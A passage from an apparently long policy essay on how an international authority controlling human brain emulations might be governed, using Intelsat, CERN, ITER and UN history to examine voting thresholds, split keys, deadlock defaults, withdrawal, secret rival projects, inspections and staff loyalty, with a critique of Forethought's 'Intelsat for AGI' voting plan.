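The Europeans accepted the 1964 terms partly because the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones. The treaty aimed to have these in force by January 1970, but it kept the interim terms in place until they were replaced, so the side with most of the votes lost nothing by waiting. Permanent terms came into force in February 1973, three years late. By then Intelsat had dozens of members with different aims, which would have slowed the talks under any rule.

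The US government's *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an internal paper from November 1968, describes an American proposal to limit any country to half the votes and require two-thirds for important decisions, which would have preserved the American veto. European governments wanted to prevent any group of up to three of the largest members from imposing or blocking a decision. American officials concluded that they could not keep the veto and considered what they might get in return for giving it up, such as a guarantee that Comsat would remain manager for some years.

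They also compared two ways of giving it up. The United States could accept fewer votes, or a rule that no one or two members could block a decision. They much preferred the rule, because the United States would keep all its votes for passing measures it wanted. They also thought a ban on any two members blocking a decision would do them little harm, since they could almost certainly find two or more other countries unwilling to overrule the United States on anything important.

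The final agreement, INTELSAT (1971), guarded against both risks. The board was to have about twenty governors, none of whom could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however few votes they held. With 40%, the United States could deny the others a two-thirds majority, but it needed three more governors on its side to block a decision that all the rest supported.

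This rule is attractive for an emulation authority because no member could paralyse or run it alone. But it would protect a state with many allies better than an isolated one. If the members were the United States, eighteen of its allies and China, the United States would probably have an effective veto but China would not.

INTELSAT also had an assembly in which every state had one vote. The American officials had written that an assembly "without much real power" should vote that way, and they wanted to give it as much prestige as possible without letting it take over the important decisions. Small states that join an emulation authority should therefore check what an equal vote allows them to decide.

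### How one definition could decide who controls AGI

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would give the United States 52% of the equity, the other eight founders a combined 15% and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would follow equity, except that companies that buy shares could not vote. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

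If states buy all the shares on sale and every share votes, the founders together hold 67% of the vote, a third of a percentage point more than they need to pass a major decision. If they lost the support of even an average-sized founder among the eight smaller ones, the rest would need votes from non-founders. The United States could block any major decision, but to pass one it would need almost 15 percentage points of the vote from other members.

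If companies buy the whole 23%, the effect on voting depends on whether their shares count towards the total, which the plan doesn't define. If the shares are excluded, only 77 points remain and the American share becomes 52/77, or 67.5%, which gives the United States a two-thirds majority by itself. If they are included as votes that nobody can cast, the United States still needs almost 15 more points and only 25 are available. States with as little as 10.4% of the equity could then block a major decision, making deadlock much more likely.

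The problem might arise on the first day, because Forethought wants to sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold shares don't count, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes while the project chose a company to build its AI and decided what values that AI should have.

The only remaining constraint would then be that two-thirds of the founders must agree. The United States would need five of the other eight, which is a serious check. But the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. It also omits the switches and the divided key. If governments signed this draft, the United States might be able to amend the treaty, decide which countries were in good standing and settle how to enforce the rules without anyone else's vote. This is probably an oversight in what Forethought presents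 as unfinished work, but it shows how easily drafters can lose a safeguard when they turn a summary into a legal text.

Intelsat's 1964 formula avoided the problem by setting the threshold at the largest member's vote plus a fixed margin, so no change in the total could let that member act alone. An emulation charter could copy this, and it should also list the number of running copies among the major decisions. Forethought's list covers when to deploy a model but not how many copies to run, and the number of copies of an emulation would largely determine how much power its owner had.

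The charter would also have to say who decides whether a question is major. If a simple majority decided, a member with 52% of the votes could classify any question as ordinary. INTELSAT let the chairman of the board rule on a similar distinction, but two-thirds of the governors present, each with one vote, could overrule the chairman.

### How many keys should open a template?

If members split the key to a template using the method in the previous section, the number of shares needed to rebuild the key works as a voting rule. This threshold may matter more than the official voting rule, because members who lose a vote can still withhold their shares.

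Suppose nine states hold one share each, and each state independently has a 10% chance of refusing a proper request to unlock the template and a 10% chance of approving an improper one. If unlocking requires all nine shares, the chance that no state refuses a proper request is 0.9 to the ninth power, or 39%, so 61% of proper requests fail. If it requires five, a proper request fails only when at least five states refuse.

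| Shares needed | Proper requests blocked | Improper requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.8% | 0.006% |
| 7 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 8 of 9 | 23% | 0.000008% |
| 9 of 9 | 61% | 0.0000001% |

The best number of shares to require depends on how much more harm it does to grant an improper request than to block a proper one. If the two kinds of request are equally common, requiring six shares is better than requiring five when granting an improper request does more than nine times as much harm, and requiring seven is better than requiring six only when it does more than 729 times as much. If there are a hundred proper requests for every improper one, these figures rise to 900 and about 73,000.

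Most delays would do little harm because the holders could try again the following week, but nobody could recall a stolen template. That favours requiring at least six holders to agree. However, the same key would be needed to restart emulations after an emergency shutdown, when a refusal could leave people suspended for months. Because the key opens the file for either purpose, the members cannot make misuse harder without also making rescue harder.

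These figures are too optimistic because states don't decide independently. Five of Forethought's nine founders already share intelligence with one another. Suppose these five always act together, with a 10% chance of doing the wrong thing, and the other four remain independent. If six shares are needed, the share of proper requests that fail rises from 0.8% to 10%, because the five can block any request by themselves. They need only one of the other four to carry out an improper request, and there is a 34% chance that at least one agrees. Improper requests therefore succeed 3.4% of the time, more than 500 times as often as before.

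Allies don't always agree, so the truth should lie between the two calculations. But allies are most likely to act together when it matters most, such as during a war scare. Holders could also fail together for technical reasons, for instance if they all kept their shares on the same type of insecure computer.

The authority could spread the shares among rivals, who would be unlikely to conspire but more likely to refuse each other's reasonable requests. If each holder had a 30% chance of refusing a proper request, the six-share rule would block 27% of proper requests. An authority that includes both the United States and China would probably be hard to capture, but it would have to plan for frequent deadlock.

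### What should happen when members can't agree?

A charter should specify what happens if a vote produces no decision, because this default strengthens whoever prefers it. If the EU fails to adopt a budget on time, it can go on spending up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. If the US Congress fails to pass one, much of the federal government shuts down, as it did for 43 days in late 2025. A minority in Congress can therefore threaten much greater disruption than a minority in the EU.

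Shutting down would be the worst default if an emulation authority's members could not agree. Under a two-thirds rule, members with just over a third of the votes could block every alternative and so end the lives of emulations that may be people. A pause would be gentler, but a minority could still suspend the emulations indefinitely or hold them hostage to win concessions.

Continuing by default is better for the emulations, but it favours members who like the existing terms. Suppose the members once voted to let the host state use 50 emulations for its own research. If a vote to renew that permission failed and the permission continued by default, the host and its allies could keep it indefinitely by blocking every alternative.

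A charter could provide that, in a deadlock, existing emulations would keep running, with company and whatever occupations they chose, but would do no work for any member. The authority would start no new copies and unlock no more templates. Every member would lose the benefits it had been getting and so have a reason to compromise, and the emulations would not suffer for the deadlock.

The authority would need money set aside for this. An emulation that draws 20 megawatts uses about 175,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost $14 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. Fifty would cost $700 million a year in electricity alone. Whenever members voted to start a copy, they could pay for a year or two of its electricity in advance, and any member that found the cost too high would have a good reason to vote against it.

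A deadlock over research raises a different problem, because rivals outside the authority may not wait. If a rival is six months behind, the authority loses its lead by pausing for six months. This matters little now, since nobody is close to a human template, but it could matter a great deal later. However, members who want to press ahead can always claim there is a rival, even when there isn't. The default could therefore be to pause disputed research unless inspectors report specific evidence of one, such as a laboratory that has imaged more human brain tissue than the limit allows.

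### Expiring vetoes, expert panels and tribunals

Intelsat's 60-day rule turned some vetoes into delays. Opponents had time to argue for changes, and both sides knew roughly who would win if those arguments failed. A similar rule would suit an emulation authority's budgets and building contracts. It would be dangerous for irreversible decisions, such as letting a member take a template home, because the majority would only have to wait. Intelsat limited this risk by still requiring 8.5 extra points after 60 days and by never relaxing the voting requirement for changes to the treaty.

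An emulation running at ten times natural speed would experience a 60-day delay as about 20 months. If the dispute concerned its treatment, the charter should either set a much shorter time limit or let the emulation slow down until the members had decided.

Expert panels are most useful when members disagree about facts. Forethought would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. An emulation authority could ask a panel whether its mouse emulation had passed the test that triggers new rules, or whether a digital twin had become accurate enough to count as an emulation. But the field is so small that many of the people qualified to serve would want the authority's grants. Members would also fight over appointments once they realised how much depended on the panel's decisions. Each member could nominate several experts, with the panel chosen from them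 by lot, to make the panel harder to pack.

A panel can't settle disagreements about values. Neuroscientists may be able to say whether an emulation would notice being paused, but they have no special authority on whether members should be allowed to pause it.

Tribunals have a similar limit. They can decide whether a member has paid its share or whether the host has broken a promise, but they can't easily decide whether to build a second template unless the treaty provides a standard to judge by. They can also be slow to set up. The 1964 agreements promised an impartial tribunal to settle legal disputes under general principles of law, and gave the members three months to agree on the details. The members opened the arbitration agreement for signature in June 1965, more than six months late, and it was still not in force when Her Majesty's Stationery Office printed the text the following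 spring. An emulation authority would need its tribunal in place before it started the first human copy, since the earliest disputes could be about a person's life.

A tribunal could also help break deadlocks by holding a share of the key. Suppose its share was added to the nine held by the states, making ten, and six were still enough. If the tribunal was as reliable as any state and independent of them all, proper requests would fail 0.16% of the time instead of 0.8%, but improper requests would succeed 0.015% of the time instead of 0.006%. The charter could allow the tribunal to use its share only after a public hearing at which the emulations, or someone they had chosen, could speak.

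## What would keep members from leaving or building a secret rival?

A member that dislikes the authority's decisions can leave, stop paying, or secretly build its own emulation while remaining a member. CERN and ITER have rules for members that leave, and CERN has some for members that don't pay. Neither forbids rival projects, because neither has much reason to object to members doing similar research at home. No treaty on emulation exists, so the conclusions below about an emulation authority are inferences from CERN and ITER, AI proposals and simple arithmetic.

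### How members may leave

A state can withdraw voluntarily, or the other members can exclude it against its will. A state that doesn't pay keeps its seat but leaves the project short of money. A state with a secret rival project may well pay early to avoid attention.

| | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Once the treaty has been in force for seven years | Once it has been in force for ten years, but never for the host |
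| What a leaver owes | Its dues until it leaves; the council can set a minimum period for each programme | Its full share of construction, plus a share of dismantling if the reactor is already running |
| Exclusion | Two-thirds of all members can remove a state that fails to meet its obligations | No procedure |
| Non-payment | A state loses its vote when it owes more than two years' dues | No penalty in the treaty |
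| Rival projects at home | Allowed | Allowed |

Under both treaties, a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the state gives notice. A departing member therefore stays for between one and two years, which gives the others time to reassign its contracts. In an emulation authority, the same period would give a departing member time to collect secrets to take home. The charter should end a member's access to secrets on the day it gives notice, even if it keeps paying.

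The waiting periods also have a loophole, because they run from the date the treaty came into force rather than the date each state joined. ITER's ten years ended in October 2017, so a country that joined today could give notice of withdrawal immediately. An emulation charter should start each member's waiting period on the date it joins.

The ITER treaty, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, does not allow the host to withdraw, presumably because the other members could not recover the parts they contributed to the reactor. The host under the treaty is Euratom, not a single country. Britain lost its participation in ITER when it left Euratom along with the EU, and in 2023 it chose to fund its own fusion programme instead of returning. If a group of states hosted an emulation authority, the charter should bar both the group and the country where the computers are located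 from withdrawing. Even then, the ban would not stop that country from seizing the site.

A state that leaves ITER keeps its licences to use the project's inventions, and the remaining members keep their licences to use that state's inventions. This is fair for fusion research, but in an emulation authority the same rule would let a state learn how to build a human template, leave, and lawfully build one.

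ITER's exit charge may also be hard to collect. If two members can't settle a dispute themselves, either can ask for mediation, but arbitration requires both to agree. CERN members, by contrast, must take unresolved disputes about their convention to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another method. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the American share of ITER should total about $6.5 billion by 2040, of which the United States had paid $2.9 billion by 2023. Allowing for its budgets since then, the United States would still owe roughly $3 billion if it left now, and nobody could force it to pay.

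### Why members have left so far

The United States helped design ITER in the 1990s with Europe, Japan and Russia, years before the present treaty. When the design phase ended in 1998, the projected cost had passed $8 billion. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Congress cut the American budget for ITER from over $50 million to $12.2 million, part of it for an orderly exit, and told the Department of Energy not to extend the agreement. The energy secretary had already signed a one-year extension from July 1998, which is why some accounts date the American departure to 1998 and others to 1999. The remaining partners then redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much. In January 2003 President Bush decided to rejoin, according to AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003).

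Spain left CERN for a similar reason. According to CERN's *Spain quits*, the organization reduced Spain's dues by 50% in 1964, 35% in 1965 and 20% in 1966. Spain asked for another 35% reduction from 1967, but CERN's finance committee refused. Spain gave notice, then asked the council to suspend the notice while the government looked for a solution. The government found none, and Spain left at the end of 1968. It rejoined in 1983, and according to CERN's *Spain rejoins*, its return revived particle physics in the country.

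Both countries left openly over money, and neither was trying to build a rival. Their partners could welcome them back because they had taken nothing dangerous with them. A state that left an emulation authority to build its own template would be much harder to readmit, because it could not prove it had deleted every copy.

Russia's case shows how much a treaty's wording can matter. Russia was only an observer at CERN, although many headlines in 2024 described CERN as expelling it. CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). CERN (2023) then announced that it would not renew its five-year cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. This gave CERN almost a year to prepare, and Russian scientists used the time to hand over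 their work to colleagues from member states, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. CERN made an exception for the international nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

ITER had no agreement about to expire. In December 2022, the head of Russia's ITER centre said that members could leave but could not expel one another, according to TASS's *Nobody can expel Russia from ITER, expert clarifies*. The EU's energy commissioner confirmed this in 2025, according to *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, a page by Leave Russia, which campaigns for companies to quit the country. General treaty law might let the other six members suspend Russia for a serious breach, but they would all have to agree, and invading Ukraine broke no promise Russia had made in the ITER treaty.

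They also had practical reasons to keep it. Russia was still delivering parts, including one of the reactor's giant ring-shaped magnets, which reached France a year after the invasion. In June ITER (2026) signed a new agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute to exchange scientific information and train young researchers. But European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) complains that Russia takes part in sensitive projects as though they had nothing to do with the war or sanctions.

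An emulation authority would need a way to remove a member's access. It could suspend the member's votes, its staff's access and its use of emulations, but leave all its duties in force. This would be safer than expulsion, because an expelled state might no longer have to admit inspectors or obey limits on scanning. The charter should also specify whether attacking another country is a ground for suspension, since the ITER treaty has no rule on it.

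### Staying without paying

A member can do serious damage without leaving. In December 2007, two months after the ITER treaty came into force, the US Congress cut a planned payment of $160 million. The Congressional Research Service puts the final budget for that year at $37 million in 2023 prices. American payments recovered the following year. In 2016 the Department of Energy assessed the effects of leaving and, AIP reported, advised Congress to stay for two more years and then reconsider.

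The United States is again paying less. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $77.5 million for ITER, down from $170.7 million in 2026 and $200 million in 2025. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* links the cut to a shift towards domestic fusion projects.

The EU staff union Renouveau & Démocratie reports in *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026) that ITER's council agreed in June to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, or a fifth of its income. The proposed American cut alone would not explain a gap that size. ITER's managers expected to lose 6–8% of posts and postponed work on about twenty systems. Yet ITER's public statement on that meeting mentioned no shortfall and reported the members' "strong commitment" to the project.

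A fusion project can postpone twenty systems and catch up later, but emulations would need electricity every day. A member that stopped paying could therefore threaten their lives without breaking any rule about how they are treated. CERN's penalty, the loss of a vote after two years of arrears, would come far too late. This is another reason to make members pay in advance for running emulations.

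### When would a member do better alone?

Suppose membership is worth 15 units to a state. Building a template alone would use resources worth 5 units and bring the state 60 units if it succeeded. If the probability of success is p, going alone is worth 60p − 5 on average. The state stays as long as this is less than 15, which means p is below 1/3.

When the authority opens, p might be 0.1, and going alone would be worth only 1. Suppose ten years of shared research then raise p to 0.4. Going alone is now worth 19, so the state leaves. The shared research created the motive to leave, since the state could not have reached 0.4 without it. A penalty of 10 for leaving would raise the limit on p from 1/3 to 1/2 and keep the state in.

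A secret rival is more tempting than an open departure because the state keeps the benefits of membership. If nobody finds out, the state gets 15 + 60p − 5, which is more than 15 whenever p is above 1/12. Even at the start, when p is 0.1, undetected cheating would leave it slightly better off.

Inspections make cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of finding a secret project before it succeeds, and a state they catch loses its membership benefits and its project and incurs a penalty of 10. Cheating is then worth (1 − d)(15 + 60p) − 10d − 5. With p at 0.1, a 4% chance of detection makes honesty the better choice. With p at 0.4, the chance of detection must be at least 39%, or 49% if there is no penalty. The authority would therefore need far better inspectors near the end of its work than at the beginning.

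One departure can also cause others. If a new rival reduced the value of staying from 15 to 11 for the remaining members, they would leave if their chance of success exceeded 27%, down from 33%. A member with a 30% chance, who would have stayed before, would now leave too.

These numbers are invented, and governments don't know their chances this precisely. They also care about things the model leaves out, such as their reputation and whether it is right to copy people. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. If shared knowledge raises the value of going alone faster than the value of staying, the authority becomes less stable as it succeeds.

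*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first powerful AI in which teams can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The danger rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. More surprisingly, it also rises when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A state that broke away from an emulation authority would add a team and probably a good deal of hostility. In emulation, fewer precautions would mean fewer tests for insanity and suffering. If the finding about knowledge carries over to emulation, inspectors should report that a rival project exists but be careful about revealing how far it has got.

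### Does the authority need a ban on outside projects?

The penalty in these calculations makes sense only if the state has broken a rule. Under the CERN convention, the laboratory should merely avoid duplicating its members' research where it can, and the ITER treaty leaves members free to use whatever they develop independently. ITER's members have used that freedom. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 industry survey that counted at least 45 companies working on fusion, 25 of them American, which had raised over $7.1 billion. About 70% of the companies surveyed expected fusion to supply electricity by the end of 2035, four years before ITER plans to use the fuel a power station would need. They may be too optimistic, but their progress has made some in Washington question what ITER still adds.

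Hausenloy and colleagues suggested enforcing MAGIC's monopoly on advanced AI with two thresholds of computing power. Developers above the lower threshold would have to report to their own governments and accept audits, and only MAGIC could train models above the higher one. Cloud companies, which already measure how much computing their customers use, would block forbidden training runs. Members would have to check each other's enforcement, but the proposal doesn't specify what laws that would require or establish whether governments would agree.

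Forethought prefers a system of permits. A member of its Intelsat for AGI could train a large model domestically if the project approved and could verify that the model could not automate much of AI research. But Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so it leaves open whether a state that left would still need permission.

Two thresholds could apply to imaging human brain tissue at synaptic detail. A laboratory might have to register any plan to image more than a cubic millimetre, and it would need the authority's permission to exceed the limit of a cubic centimetre suggested earlier. Building a human template outside the authority would be illegal at any scale.

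A funding body or shared laboratory would not need such a ban. While researchers are still working on flies and mice, outside projects provide useful competition and usually publish their results. The ban becomes important when the authority starts on a human template, but by then some members may be close enough to success to vote against it. The founders should therefore write the ban into the first charter, to take effect upon the first successful mouse emulation.

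### What could inspectors find?

A secret project that started from a human brain would leave several kinds of evidence. The equipment estimates in the table come from earlier sections, and the ways of hiding the evidence are inferences.

| Evidence | Why inspectors might notice | How a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | A ten-year scan might need anything from 120 to 12,000 | Spread them over universities and hospitals |
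| Stored images | About half a million large hard drives, even after compression | Trace neurons as the images arrive, then delete the images |
| Preserved brains | Staff must preserve the tissue very soon after death, usually with permits | Use one good brain from a military hospital |
| Computers | 20,000 processors and 20 megawatts per emulation | Use 2% of a data centre with a million processors |
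| Specialists | Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation today | Train new ones, or let AI do the work |

None of these is as clear a sign as a uranium mine, but inspectors could combine them. Purchases of diamond knives and microscope parts would mean little by themselves, but they would mean more if the same country's best connectomics researchers had stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Reading journals is also much less intrusive than following scientists.

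The inspectors' chance of finding a secret project depends most on how long the project takes. If they have a 5% chance each year of finding a project that takes ten years, their overall chance is 40%, just above the 39% needed in the model. If better microscopes shorten the project to two years, that chance falls to 10%, and they would need a 22% chance each year to get back to 39%.

False alarms would be common. If inspectors monitored 1,000 brain laboratories and wrongly suspected 1% of them each year, they would have ten false alarms and probably no true ones. An alarm should therefore lead to a visit within days, and only evidence found during that visit should lead to penalties.

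Some projects would almost certainly escape detection. A state that ran a stolen template would leave almost none of this evidence. The authority could not rely on cloud companies to report it, because a government can use its own data centres or order a company to keep quiet. A small team could also perfect the methods on mice and do everything else the rules allow, leaving only the human scan for later.

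A state following that last strategy would withdraw lawfully as part of its plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, having already developed much of what it needed, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The authority could keep its ban on outside templates and its right to inspect in force for, say, twenty years after a member withdraws. A determined state would ignore these terms, but the other members would at least have a clear breach to act on.

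### How to make loyalty pay

**Dividing knowledge** among members would reduce p, each member's chance of succeeding alone. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC's scientists to work in separate compartments under strict background checks. An emulation authority could similarly assign imaging to one member, neuron tracing to another and model fitting to a third. If this held p to 0.25, leaving would be worth only 10 and no penalty would be necessary. But the member that fitted the model would learn the most valuable part, so that work should go to a member with few computers of its own. Compartments would also make it harder for members to check each other's results, and would do little to stop employees from taking knowledge home.

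**Forfeited stakes** are easier to enforce if members pay them in advance. Each member could deposit several years' dues with a bank in a country outside the authority and lose the money if a tribunal found that it had built a rival. The deposit would have to be large, because a government that expected a human template to determine its place in the world might write off a few billion dollars as a cost of the project. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and Russia still continued its war in Ukraine.

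Extra benefits may be better than either. In the model, raising the value of membership from 15 to 25 deters both open departures and secret rivals exactly as well as a penalty of 10, provided that members lose the extra benefit when they leave or inspectors catch them. The authority could provide the extra benefit without collecting anything from an unwilling state. For example, members who have belonged for ten years might get more of the emulations' work, if the emulations agreed to do it. But someone has to pay for the benefits, while a threat costs nothing until somebody carries it out.

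Non-members also need a reason not to build their own template. An outsider with nothing to lose would build one whenever 60p was more than 5, where p is its chance of success, so any chance above 8% would be enough. If it received benefits worth 7 for accepting inspections and building no template, it would build one only if its chance of success was above 20%. Forethought's payments to countries in good standing work this way. These payments must stay well below what members get, or members would have little reason to keep paying.

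**Sanctions** would probably be the weakest of the four remedies against a state that already had a template. Hausenloy and colleagues propose ending sales of advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to states that broke the moratorium. That could slow a rival before it finished, but chips already in its data centres would keep running for years. Governments also make exceptions when sanctions hurt something they value, as they did for ITER. An emulation authority that depended on one member for microscopes or electricity would also find it hard to punish that member.

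### Who would keep the scans and the emulations?

If enough members left, the rest might have to wind up the authority. CERN must dissolve if it has fewer than five members, and can dissolve at any time if all its members agree. Switzerland, where CERN has its seat, would then manage the liquidation. Only states that were still members would share any surplus, so a state that had already left would get nothing, however much it had paid.

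The ITER treaty can be ended early only if all the parties agree, and they must allow enough time and money for a safe shutdown. France would receive the reactor, but would still have to use it only for peaceful purposes and report to the other members as it dismantled it. All the members' licences would continue.

Both arrangements leave the host in control when the authority ends, which would be dangerous if the host received a human scan or template. Giving every member a copy would be little better, since each extra copy could be stolen. Encrypted templates could go to a trustee in a third country, with the key still split among the former members.

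The raw scans are too large to move easily, so the simplest way to keep them from the host would be to delete them. But scanning destroys the brain, and if the first emulation was poor, the scan might be all that remained of the donor. A later team might be able to use it to build a better emulation. The authority should therefore ask donors before the scan whether they would want it kept or deleted after a break-up, and set aside money to carry out their wishes.

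CERN's formula divides property in proportion to contributions, which is absurd when the property may be people. If the authority had 50 running emulations, a member that paid 20% of the budget would receive ten, and one that paid 0.17% would receive less than a tenth of a person. Giving each of ten members a copy of all 50 would create 450 more people who had not asked to exist, and would need ten million processors. Selling the emulations and dividing the proceeds would mean selling people as slaves.

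States have separated without dividing up their people in this way. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, the Czech Republic and Slovakia divided most federal property roughly two to one, in line with their populations, but they did not assign citizens by ratio. People had the citizenship of one republic or the other, and many could choose to change it. Emulations should likewise choose where to go, and take their own files with them. At least two members would have to promise, when they joined, to admit any emulation that asked and recognise it as a person. Otherwise, an emulation might have nowhere to go except the country that already held its computers.

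The emulations would also need money. At the prices assumed earlier, running one would cost $134 million a year, with $14 million going to electricity and $120 million to processors, which would cost $600 million to replace every five years. A fund that earned 3% above inflation would need about $4.5 billion to support one emulation indefinitely. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the fund would need only about $4.5 million, but the authority could not count on that.

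Two of ITER's rules are worth copying. It must build up a fund for dismantling its reactor while it is still running experiments, and members that leave must pay their share of the dismantling costs. Under CERN's convention, only the states that are still members when the organization dissolves have to cover a deficit. That rule would give each member of an emulation authority a reason to leave before the others. If ten equal members were $10 billion short, each would owe $1 billion, but if five left in time, the remaining five would owe $2 billion each.

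ITER's fund goes to the host along with the reactor. Money for an emulation should instead belong to the emulation, and an independent trustee should use it to pay whichever state or company runs the emulation. The payments would end if the emulation stopped running, so a new host could not switch it off and keep the money.

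## Would staff serve the authority or their home governments?

Some staff would probably serve their home governments, and the authority might never learn which ones. A government with a helper inside could copy a template without leaving the authority or building a secret rival, and a host state could order its own citizens on the staff to help. International organisations have struggled with divided loyalties for a century. Nobody seems to have studied the problem for an emulation authority, so everything below about one is inference.

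### The ideal of an international civil servant

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and forbids member states to try to influence them. In his lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld (1961) traced this rule to the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The League's planners at first assumed that nine national secretaries would each bring a national staff. Eric Drummond, the League's first head, instead hired people who answered only to the League. In 1945 most governments rejected a proposal to require each government's approval before the UN hired its citizens, because that would have let governments pressure the Secretary-General.

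The consultants who designed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 also wanted a truly international staff. They expected good people to apply because atomic energy fascinated the whole world and because a body that did research would attract better staff than one that only policed others, according to their chapter on organisation, which Atomic Archive reproduces. They also hoped that a staff from many countries would help each government feel close to the authority. This hope is hard to reconcile with Article 100, since an employee who keeps a government in close touch may soon pass on secrets. The chapter has no rule about whose orders the staff would follow.

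Career staff expect to spend their working lives at the organisation. Others are seconded, meaning that their government lends them to it, usually for a few years. The commission that prepared the UN's rules in 1945 doubted that people could put the international interest first while they depended on their governments "for their future". Hammarskjöld, who quoted the commission, valued seconded experts for particular tasks but thought the UN would be under serious strain if short-term officials made up more than about a third of its staff.

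An emulation authority would be tempted to exceed Hammarskjöld's limit on seconded staff, because few people have the necessary skills and many would not give up a university post for good. With 500 staff, the limit would allow 166 on secondment. They could work on flies and mice while career staff handled the human templates.

### American loyalty tests

The United States helped write Article 100 and soon put it under strain. In 1949 the State Department began to worry about American communists at the UN and made a secret arrangement with the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie. Matthews (1953) told American embassies in *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* that the department sent Lie adverse comments on some employees and applicants, but kept them very brief because the evidence was classified.

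A grand jury in New York and two congressional subcommittees investigated in 1952. The grand jury indicted nobody. But some witnesses, including UN employees, refused to answer questions about communism and espionage, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Lie dismissed several of these employees. He also consulted three lawyers, who advised him to dismiss any active member of the American Communist Party. According to Time magazine, about 2,000 Americans worked for the UN then.

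In January 1953 President Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which required federal investigators to check every American who worked for the UN or was being considered for a job there. Their sources included schools, former employers and FBI files. A board would then decide whether there was reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the US government, and the State Department would pass the board's findings to the Secretary-General. The same procedure could apply at any other international organisation the United States belonged to.

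The Secretary-General still made the final decision, but under threat. Matthews expected Congress to withhold money from the UN, or to ban Americans from working there without clearance, if the General Assembly resisted. Members of several delegations privately objected that no independent staff could survive on such terms. The Harvard Crimson's *Plate Glass and Politics* described a staff demoralised by fear.

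The investigators were also checking for loyalty to the United States rather than to the UN. An American who secretly passed UN documents to Washington would still have been loyal to the United States. An emulation authority would need to know whether candidates were loyal to the authority, and a government would be unlikely to report its own spies. But the authority would still need governments' records because, like the UN, it could not run an investigation service comparable to theirs. It could reduce the risk of missing a spy by asking several governments about each candidate, including a rival of the candidate's own.

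Eleven of the dismissed Americans took their cases to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which found the dismissals illegal and awarded compensation. Some governments didn't want to pay, but the International Court of Justice advised by nine votes to three, in *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), that the General Assembly could not refuse the $179,420 it owed. The Court reasoned that the tribunal was a real court whose judgments bound the UN, and that control of the budget gave the Assembly no right to disown a debt. But it added that the Assembly could change the tribunal's statute to allow review of its awards. An emulation authority should put its staff tribunal in the treaty itself, so that a majority angered by one case could not easily change the rules.

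### Soviet staff and the three-headed secretariat

The Soviet Union barely claimed that its citizens at the UN were independent. They served fixed five-year terms, lived together in one compound and then went home, according to the press report *'Master Spy' Gives Newsletter at U.N. a New Slant on Events*. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) counted 773 Soviet citizens in UN organisations, including 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency. It estimated that a quarter were intelligence officers, and that all the Soviet employees had to help the KGB when asked. Employees handed their UN salaries to a clerk at the Soviet mission, who returned a diplomat's pay plus 10%. The Soviet government gained about $20 million a year this way, or roughly $26,000 per employee.

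American intelligence agencies prepared that report, so its figures should be treated with some caution. But Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet official at the UN who later defected, described a similar system. He often received explicit instructions at the Soviet mission's morning briefings, according to *Spying at the U.N.*

Soviet officials also used some UN posts to gain control of others. The committee describes a Soviet director of personnel in Geneva who hired allies on temporary contracts so that they could later apply for permanent jobs as internal candidates. When a KGB agent in a senior political post went home for a year, a Spanish manual labourer who worked under Soviet supervision held the post until the agent returned. An emulation authority would have to protect its personnel office from control by any one government almost as carefully as it protected its laboratories.

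Before 1954 the Soviet Union sent few people to work at the UN, partly because it feared that international status would lead them to defect. That fear suggests that the status has some value to employees, at least if they can rely on it for an income and a place to live.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, denied that anyone could be neutral. In a speech recorded in the United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960), he accused Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld of siding with the West in the Congo. He argued that no single person could be fair to capitalist, socialist and neutral countries, and admitted that the West would not trust a socialist Secretary-General either. He proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one from each group. When critics predicted paralysis, he replied that the three would have to find decisions that suited everyone, and that nobody could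 enforce one-sided decisions anyway.

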